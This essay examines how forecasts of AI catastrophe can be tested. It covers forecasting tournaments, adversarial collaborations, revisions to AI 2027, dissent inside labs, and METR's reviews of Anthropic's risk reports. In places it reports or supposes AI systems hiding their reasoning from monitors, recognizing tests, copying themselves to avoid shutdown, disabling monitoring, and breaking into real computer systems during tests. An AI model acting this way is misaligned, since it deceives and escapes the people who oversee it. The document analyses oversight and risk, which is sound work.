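Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in time for the score to help. If extinction happens, there will be no one left to score the forecast, and if the forecast concerns the year 2100, most of today's forecasters will die before the result is known. Even then, a single outcome would be weak evidence of who forecast better. Suppose one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, another puts it at 0.1%, and the century ends safely. The second person gets the better Brier score, but a safe century would still have had an 80% chance if the true risk had been 20%.

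### Substitutes for waiting

The simplest substitute is to score people's forecasts on near-term questions, such as how well AI will do on a mathematics test in three years. This helps only if people who are right about near-term AI progress also tend to be right about the danger from later AI.

Conditional forecasts tie a near-term event to the distant risk. A forecaster estimates the chance of catastrophe if the event happens and the chance if it doesn't, and the two have to fit the forecaster's present estimate:

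*P* = *c* × *p*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *p*₀

Here *P* is the present estimate, *c* is the chance that the event happens, *p*₁ is the estimate the forecaster would hold if it happened, and *p*₀ is the estimate if it didn't. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 20% and sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If this person would raise the estimate to 28% if that happened, they must lower it to 15.7% if it didn't.

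One can also use the equation to check whether an organization treats opposite results consistently. If an event would raise the organization's estimate, then the event not happening must lower it, though perhaps only slightly if the event was unlikely.

A third approach is to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger dispute. The most useful are those on which the two sides expect different answers but agree on what each answer would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine one person who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about whether growth will take off, so by 2030 they will mostly agree about the risk.

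### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to forecast better, ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and specialists. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The 172 questions covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, over periods from a few years to the rest of the century.

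The median AI specialist gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Specialists were also more pessimistic than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the gap was much smaller.

Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirming evidence when the results are unlikely to embarrass them. They support this explanation with two findings: the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other participants were.

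The first of these findings is weak evidence of bias, because someone who expects danger only from much more capable AI would also make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. The second is harder to explain that way, and is what we would expect from people who mostly talk to others who share their fears. Superforecasters had no feedback on their long-range forecasts either, so their low estimates may also be biased.

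### Looking for cruxes

Some readers of the results thought the two sides had not talked enough, or that the specialists included too few people who could make the case for AI risk well. The institute tested both ideas in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together and settle in advance what evidence would count. It recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants. Open Philanthropy paid for the project and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants, so that group came largely from the close-knit community that already took the risk seriously.

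Over eight weeks, the skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group spent a median of 31. They debated online and in about 35 moderated video calls, where each person had to summarize the other's view. Together with the researchers, they proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made forecasts on 33 of these, taking ten minutes for each, and spent about an hour on each of a few promising ones.

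The skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization) from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to new government and public attention to AI rather than to the debate.

Each side could summarize most of the other's arguments, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle. The one notable gap was that the skeptics' summaries left out the concerned group's argument that survival would require many things to go right.

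The table gives median answers for some of the candidate cruxes. Each median can come from a different person, so the rows don't have to satisfy the equation above.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
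| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| A six-month pause | 5% | 9% / 21.8% | 3% | 0.09% / 0.10% |

The METR question did the most to bring the sides together, but the researchers expected its answer to close only about 5% of the gap, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for a typical pair. A positive finding would raise the median skeptic's estimate tenfold, but only to 1%. Arithmetic also limits how far skeptics can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a 10% chance of ever going above 1%, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

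Each group's estimates depended heavily on what its own peers would come to think. This could be sensible, since trusted colleagues who change their minds have probably learned something. But if everyone in an organization waits for respected colleagues to change their minds first, the whole organization may fail to respond to evidence that should have persuaded them all.

A pause group would be wrong to quote the last row as proof that a pause would more than halve the risk, because most participants seem to have been forecasting everything that a pause would imply about the world. A world that has agreed on a pause probably has governments that take the danger seriously, and those governments might have lowered the risk even without a pause. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that conditional forecasts generally have this flaw, because they show which events go together,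 while policymakers want to know which event causes which.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at most economically valuable thinking by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30% chance of extinction or some other severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Several skeptics considered even their own figures alarming, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

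In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader argued that the case for high risk had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records, and that this was a strong sign the case was weak. The reader added that superforecasters had little to lose by admitting a mistake, whereas safety researchers would have to give up the belief that their work might save the world. Another reader pointed out that anyone predicting a break with history needs a longer argument than someone predicting more of the same. The first reader accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when they have to be long.

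Adversarial collaborations sometimes change people's beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% called it complicated. Those scholars could usually run a study together and look at the result, whereas the participants in the AI project would have to wait until 2030 for most of their results.

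### Who was wrong about AI progress

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI did much better than either group expected on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. The table shows the probability each group gave each result.

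| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Four surprises in the same direction are less damning than they look, because they are not independent tests. One mistake, such as underestimating how fast language models would improve, could have caused them all. The forecasters also did not underestimate technology in general. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as was actually captured.

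Across all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. More importantly for organizations deciding whom to trust, short-range accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on existential risk. The specialists' better record on AI is a reason to give more weight to their forecasts of AI progress, but so far it gives little support to their forecasts of catastrophe.

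The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, superforecasters and the public. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems with million-dollar rewards. In the summer of 2026, as Alexander reports, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year, but AI did solve one.

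The panel's members have been raising their estimates of how much AI will matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares their answers from mid-2025 and nine months later on a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040. Experts moved from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel also forecast the length of software tasks, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. In early May, while the survey was still open, METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

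Superforecasters have adjusted their forecasts more than the experts have. They now expect AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the median expert expects this by 2030. One would hope for such adjustment from people who score their forecasts, although it came after several years of errors in the same direction.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but allowing six to 18 months for whatever they promised in six would have worked well. Todd has an interest in this conclusion, having argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but also reports that the numbers in the 2025 article were too low.

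A pause group can fairly use this record against anyone who says that AI is progressing slowly. The record also counts in favour of the labs' leaders, but only as forecasters of what their products will be able to do. It doesn't show whether they can control those products.

### Whether predictions of catastrophe can be tested

"Unfalsifiable stories of doom", an essay by Mechanize's founders about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that nothing observed before a catastrophe could count against the book's prediction of one. Bad behaviour by AI systems would confirm the prediction, and good behaviour could mean that the systems are still too weak to do harm or are hiding their goals.

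Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the route to it. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water, even without knowing where each molecule will go. They also argue that the decisive test comes only when AI is powerful enough to defeat humanity, and that people can't try again if that test fails.

The ice cube comparison is weak, because people are confident that ice melts after seeing it happen many times, and nobody has observed a superintelligence. The point about the decisive test is stronger. A claim can be true even if the only conclusive test would be fatal, so calling it unfalsifiable doesn't refute it. But confidence in the claim must then come from the argument alone. If MIRI also wants to count the disturbing behaviour of some AI systems as evidence for its claim, then by the equation it must count the absence of such behaviour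 as evidence against it, and it could say how much that absence would lower its confidence.

The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration named events that would lower their estimates considerably, most of them with a deadline of 2030, so the charge doesn't apply to everyone who fears a catastrophe either.

A lab's claim that it can keep its models safe can be as hard to refute as MIRI's. Today's models may behave well because the lab's methods work, or because the models can't yet do much harm. If the lab takes a test that finds nothing as evidence that the model is safe, and a test that finds a problem as evidence that its testing works, it counts both results in its favor.

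The lab can fix this more easily, because its methods can fail visibly without killing anyone. If a lab had published a probability for an incident like the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, outsiders could now begin to score that forecast. Labs' safety policies also set thresholds for acting on dangerous abilities, but these thresholds are not forecasts of whether the safeguards will hold.

Some researchers think a single probability is the wrong way to express such beliefs. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, uses the example of a die with a star on at least one side and at most four, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. A pause group or a lab could report such a range for the risk from AI, which would separate what it knows from what it can't rule out. But a wide enough range can't be wrong, so the organization would still need narrower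 forecasts on near-term questions.

### How the authors of *AI 2027* revise their forecasts

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years and may destroy humanity. They included many numbers that others could check, and offered prizes for the best competing scenarios. Their organization, the AI Futures Project, also proposes policies for slowing AI down, so it has something to lose if AI progresses slowly.

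The title of AI 2027 led many readers to believe that the authors thought AGI more likely than not by 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The two differ because the forecast has a long tail of later years, which makes the median later than the most likely year.

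Outsiders also criticized the model behind the scenario's timeline, and in December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new one. Two months later, the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about a year and a half. In July the group raised the figure to about 75%. One author conceded that their original estimate of how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025 had been too high, because they had not yet seen a METR study showing otherwise.

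Then their forecasts moved the other way:

- **April 2026.** Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI taking over all coding at a leading company had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Among other reasons, they now thought that the length of task AI could handle was doubling every four months or so, and no longer every five and a half.
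- **August 2026.** Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said that relying on task length had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knew what length would correspond to full automation. They added methods based on programmers' productivity and company revenue, which changed their dates only slightly.
- **November 2026.** METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the original scenario. All the group's forecasters now expected AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed it down.

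This is a better record of self-correction than most committed organizations have. The group published a grade that made it look too alarmist while its critics were saying it was. Its revisions have gone in both directions, and it gave reasons for each that others could dispute.

The group still grades its own work, and some of its revisions leave plenty of room for judgement. In April, for example, Kokotajlo cut the length of task that AI would need to master from three years to one because a new model seemed so impressive. The November revision relied heavily on one estimate, and METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The next set of grades would be more convincing if an outsider assigned them using rules the group had set in advance.

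When forecasters publish their exact questions, readers can also catch mistakes that the forecasters missed. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its expert panel, critics noticed that one question had asked what share of panelists would later say that AI had progressed rapidly. The average expert's answer was 23%, and the report presented it as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two are different, because someone could expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and still be certain that progress would not be rapid. The institute corrected the wording, according to a comment below its *Introducing LEAP*.

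### Worldview investigations at Open Philanthropy

A funder can let outsiders check its reasoning before anyone can score its conclusions. In 2019 Open Philanthropy was setting up a team to examine the beliefs behind its spending on AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith recalls that the team summed up these beliefs as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Staff wrote long public reports on when powerful AI might arrive, how quickly it might then improve, how much it might change the economy, and how it might cause a catastrophe.

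The team wanted thoughtful readers to be able to understand its views, even if they did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff or advisers, and then either agree or explain where the team had gone wrong. Its model was GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its calculations for programmes such as malaria nets. The team knew that most people would never read the reports closely, but some could check a sample. If a tenth of a report's claims were faulty, a reader who checked ten at random would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one faulty claim.

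Splitting the case into parts also helps critics say which part they reject. Someone may accept that powerful AI is coming soon but doubt that it will seek power. A funder that publishes only its overall estimate can't learn from its critics which part they doubt.

The adversarial collaboration is a rough test of this approach. Its skeptics read a series by Holden Karnofsky that drew on much of this research, along with other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Afterward, they could explain most of the argument but were largely unpersuaded. By the team's own standard that is a partial success, because the skeptics also explained which steps they doubted. It is less clear what Open Philanthropy should have done next. Funders could publish a short reply to the best objections, saying which ones had changed an estimate or a grant.

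### A worked example of written update conditions

Suppose a group that advocates pausing AI development puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 40%, and an AI lab puts it at 5%. Each writes down three observations that would count against its position, the date by which it will check for them, and the estimate it would hold if they occurred.

| | Chance of event | New estimate if it happens | New estimate if not |
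|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause group (now 40%)** | | | |
| By 30 June 2027, outside testers with full access try 100 randomly chosen situations and find no attempt by a leading model to avoid shutdown | 30% | 33% | 43% |
| By 31 December 2027, METR finds that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research has fallen since 2026 | 20% | 32% | 42% |
| By 31 December 2028, the United States and China are inspecting each other's largest AI data centres | 10% | 22% | 42% |
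| **Lab (now 5%)** | | | |
| By 30 June 2027, outside testers get the lab's best model to disable its own monitoring | 20% | 9% | 4% |
| By 31 December 2027, a model acts outside its test environment for a day before staff notice | 10% | 14% | 4% |
| By 31 December 2028, a safety method that worked on one model fails on its successor | 25% | 8% | 4% |

Every row satisfies the equation. In the first, 0.3 × 33 + 0.7 × 43 = 40. If an organization instead wrote "33% if it happens, 40% if not," the weighted average would be about 38%, not 40%. The organization would have to admit either that the event wouldn't reassure it that much or that the event's absence should worry it more.

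If all three of a group's events happened, and each was independent evidence, the pause group's estimate would fall to about 13% and the lab's would rise to about 34%. The real changes would probably be smaller, because the events overlap. For example, a model that disables its monitoring is also more likely to go unnoticed for a day.

If none of the six events happened, however, the pause group's estimate would rise to about 47% and the lab's would fall to about 2.5%. They would end up further apart even though both had followed their own rules. To avoid this, each should also write down how it would respond to the other's three observations. If the same observation would raise one organization's estimate and lower the other's, they have a specific disagreement to argue about.

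Who judges the outcomes and which observations are chosen matter more than the scoring arithmetic. Someone outside the organization should decide whether each event has happened, particularly for an AI lab, which controls most of the evidence about its own models. The observations also have to be surprising enough to be informative. For example, a pause group would commit itself to very little by promising to relax if every lab shut down.

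AI forecasters can now supply an outside estimate for the "chance of event" column at little cost. Alexander reports that they match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and they have underestimated AI progress, as people have. An organization should therefore check anything they enter in the other columns.

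### Whether calibration training helps

Short training improves forecasts on questions that resolve soon. In a four-year series of geopolitical tournaments for American intelligence agencies, Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues gave some forecasters less than an hour of instruction in probability and common biases. The trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters. With the same improvement, an organization's score of 0.28 would fall to about 0.25 or 0.26.

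Calibration learned on one kind of question doesn't transfer reliably to others. In a 1980 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, people made 200 probability judgements in each of eleven sessions and received detailed feedback. Their calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A lab or a group campaigning for a pause could therefore get most of the benefit in an afternoon, but should practise on questions close to its own work, such as next year's test results or whether a bill will pass.

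Combining people's forecasts may be worth as much effort as training the forecasters. In the tournament on existential risk, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. Taking the median removes errors that differ from person to person, so it helps less in an organization whose staff all lean the same way.

There is much less evidence about long-range questions. Questions in one large forecasting project stayed open for an average of 214 days, and most research on forecasting covers periods of two years or less. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tetlock and others of forecasts over 25 years. On some slow-moving political questions, experts did better than simple extrapolation from past rates, though they were far less accurate than over two years. This is mildly encouraging about expertise, but it doesn't show that calibration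 training improves 25-year forecasts, let alone forecasts of unprecedented events.

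## Internal dissent and outside review

Practice at forecasting does little for an organization whose members all make the same mistake. Somebody, whether a colleague or an invited outsider, has to notice the mistake and say so, and the rest have to listen. Psychologists have tested which kinds of disagreement make people think harder, and METR's reviews of Anthropic since 2025 give some idea of what an outsider can achieve.

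### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

Organizations that want more disagreement often appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group regardless of their own view. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published experiments comparing this role with real dissent. In one, described in Spirituality & Health (2018), participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant favoured a low award and learned that two others agreed. In some groups the fourth member agreed as well. In others the fourth member argued for a high award, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers had scripted every argument, so the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made the same case.

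When the participants listed their thoughts afterwards, those who had faced a sincere dissenter tended to have considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had mostly found more reasons for their original view. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. But one real challenge to a unanimous majority frees others to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong.

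Participants might have dismissed the devil's advocate because they assumed the advocate secretly agreed with them. In another experiment, the researchers told some groups what the devil's advocate really believed. Real dissenters stimulated better thinking even when the devil's advocate sincerely held the assigned view, so the assignment itself seems to weaken the effect.

These experiments measured how people thought, not whether they reached the right answer. In other experiments, each group member gets different facts about several options, and the best option becomes obvious only when the members pool those facts. Groups whose members start out disagreeing find that option more often, even if nobody favours it at first.

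A lab deciding whether to release a model should therefore include an employee who opposes the release in the discussion, and a pause group planning a protest should include a volunteer who thinks the protest will backfire. If nobody disagrees, having everyone write down the weakest points in the group's case is probably better than having one person play the critic. That exercise reduced bias among the bargainers in the motorcycle experiment, perhaps because they had to find the objections themselves.

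### When having to justify a view helps

Dissent is easy to ignore unless the people making the decision have to answer it. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on what happens when people expect to justify their judgements to others. This expectation often doesn't help, and sometimes it makes bias worse. People think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience also needs to care about accuracy, and to care more about how they reasoned than what they concluded.

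Philip Tetlock's earlier experiments suggest why these conditions matter. People who knew their audience's politics tended to shift their stated views towards them, which takes little thought. Those who didn't know tried to anticipate objections from several directions. People who had committed themselves before learning that they would have to justify their views mostly looked for ways to defend them. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that people must not feel under pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

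Labs and pause groups often ask people to explain their judgments too late, or to someone whose opinion they already know. An employee assessing a model that executives are eager to release knows what the executives hope to read. A campaigner asked to justify a slogan that is already on placards will probably defend it rather than reconsider it. Both would think more carefully if they had to explain themselves earlier, to someone whose opinion they couldn't guess.

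An organization should score its staff's accuracy on questions that resolve soon, which qualifies the advice to judge people by their reasoning and not their results. In a later ten-month forecasting tournament, researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand people to be held accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. People held accountable for accuracy forecast better than those held accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time, but the reasoning group shared more useful knowledge with others. For the risk of extinction, reviewers have little to judge except the reasoning.

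### Prizes for criticism

Open Philanthropy tried paying for disagreement in its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest. It awarded $225,000 for six essays on when AGI might arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe, including $50,000 for each of the two best. Most of the winners challenged beliefs common among the people Open Philanthropy funded. One essay argued that interest rates would be higher if financial markets expected AGI soon, and another gave a less than 1% chance that AI would by default learn to deceive its trainers about its goals. When Open Philanthropy announced the winners, it warned that its judges did not endorse every argument. It did not report any change in its own estimates or grants in that announcement, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the essays had changed anyone's mind.

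GiveWell, the charity evaluator, ran a Change Our Mind Contest in 2022, with first prizes of $20,000 for critiques of its cost-effectiveness calculations. The contest followed a critique from the Happier Lives Institute, a research non-profit, which pointed out that GiveWell assumed the benefits of deworming children would not fade. GiveWell gave the institute $20,000 too, and estimated that accounting for fading would make deworming 10% to 30% less cost-effective.

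GiveWell's critics had an easier job because they could change one number in a spreadsheet and see how the result changed. A funder with a view on AI could make criticism equally easy to act on by publishing its estimates, and the assumptions behind them, before a contest and again afterwards. It should also let outsiders help pick the winners, since staff may prefer clever objections that don't threaten the funder's position.

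Prizes are unlikely to attract the people who know the most. Someone whose organization depends on a funder for $500,000 a year won't risk that money for a $50,000 prize, and an employee would have to risk their career.

### Employees who disagree

Many lab employees disagree with their employers about safety. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

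A report that "many" employees at an AI lab are worried could mean thirty people or half the staff, and worried employees are probably more willing than others to talk to reporters. But labs tend to attract people who trust them and pay them partly in shares, so fears that persist among lab employees are stronger evidence of danger than the same fears in a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. If a lab surveyed its staff anonymously and published the results, outsiders would know how common the fears were.

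Such a survey is easy to do badly. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, crude answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Small samples are a particular problem when only a minority of staff are worried. If one employee in ten considers a model dangerous, a random sample of 16 will include none of them almost one time in five.

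Employees can also be wrong about their own work. In 2025 METR timed 16 experienced programmers, who thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. A lab would learn more by asking staff to estimate the probability of something it can check later, such as outside reviewers finding a serious flaw in its next risk report. It should ask before executives announce a decision, so that staff don't know which answer would please them.

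Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company and to keep the promise itself secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, refused to sign, although his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed, and the company dropped the terms, released former employees from their promises and said it would not take anyone's earned shares.

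Terms like these also hurt a lab that has nothing to hide, because they make its former employees' silence less reassuring. Suppose the public thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab has a serious safety problem, and that five departing employees would know about any such problem. If each would have an independent 50% chance of speaking out about it, silence from all five lowers the probability of a problem to 3%. If the terms cut each person's chance of speaking out to 5%, the same silence lowers it only to 44%.

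Protection for dissenters works best if it is in place before there is bad news to report, as Bénabou recommends. A California law written by Scott Wiener and signed in September 2025 barred large AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It also required the companies to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, but it did not give employees a general right to tell the public.

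Some labs employ people to criticize their safety claims. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team writes its own review of the company's case that a model is safe. An internal team can see confidential evidence and knows where to look, but its members work for the same company as the people whose work they review, and often hold the same kind of shares. Their findings are more credible if outsiders can read them, as METR did in its first review of an Anthropic risk report.

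### METR's first review of Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued in a report that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. METR began reviewing the report in August, using an unredacted draft, a draft of the stress-testing team's review and other internal material. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published in October, METR agreed that the risk was low.

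METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One concerned the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, which monitors read for signs of bad intentions. If developers penalize a model for suspicious reasoning during training, it may learn to hide the reasoning while keeping the intentions. Anthropic first answered that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

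METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, so that staff who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not yet seen the answers. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed only one volunteer and found no substantial inconsistencies. The method was promising, but one interview could not confirm much.

An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. METR still thought Anthropic was too confident in its tests of the models' behaviour. A model might learn to recognize a test without writing that it had. METR also advised Anthropic to make more predictions about its models' performance in advance, which would help calibrate its expectations.

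METR could not verify everything it was told, including Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into different models. Its staff acknowledged that their methods would not have worked against a company determined to game the review. The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can correct honest mistakes, but much weaker evidence about whether they could catch a lab trying to deceive them.

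Later reviews were harsher. METR agreed with the conclusion of the February 2026 section on automated research, but only because of other evidence, and would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic revised some of its reports in response to METR's criticism, and METR published separate reviews of the original and revised versions, as it did for the Opus 4.6 sabotage report (METR, 2026). Readers can then see what the first version got wrong, which a quiet correction would have hidden.

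Preparing for a review can also expose mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it found some it had overlooked, which included a fourth incident (Anthropic, 2026). The company also withdrew its July claim that the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and that it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs. METR had not yet reported the results of its own investigation, so Anthropic deserves the credit for this correction.

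### The August report and the threshold

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report for August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how this differed from the private version, which METR saw. Privately, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

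The public statement may have been literally true, but it was badly calibrated. Suppose Anthropic saw a 40% chance that the factor was above two. A reader who took the statement to mean 0% would have an expected Brier score of 0.40 on that question, compared with 0.24 for a reader who was told 40%.

A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models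 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. METR published its estimate of a twofold speed-up on 5 November. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the estimate as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

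Anthropic's policy allows it to rely on expectations, and the evidence on observed progress was uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main benchmark estimate was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. But relying on expectations let Anthropic accept that it had met the threshold without accepting that it had misjudged its progress in August. Outsiders can't tell when or why those expectations changed. A lab could avoid this doubt by stating in advance which measurements would count and by publishing its estimate as a range.

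### What Anthropic let METR publish

Anthropic gave METR much more access for the November assessment than for the first review, but then removed much more from the public version.

| Published | What METR examined | Anthropic's power over the text | How Anthropic used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, other internal material, answers from staff | Review before publication | No changes |
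| 20 October 2026 | Internal version of the August report's section on misalignment | Veto or redaction | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
| 5 November 2026 | Eleven weeks of access to internal data, about 15 interviews | Redaction of anything non-public | Removed most of the key evidence |

The review of 20 October was small and was done under older terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that they had changed none of their conclusions and expected different terms in future. Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's.

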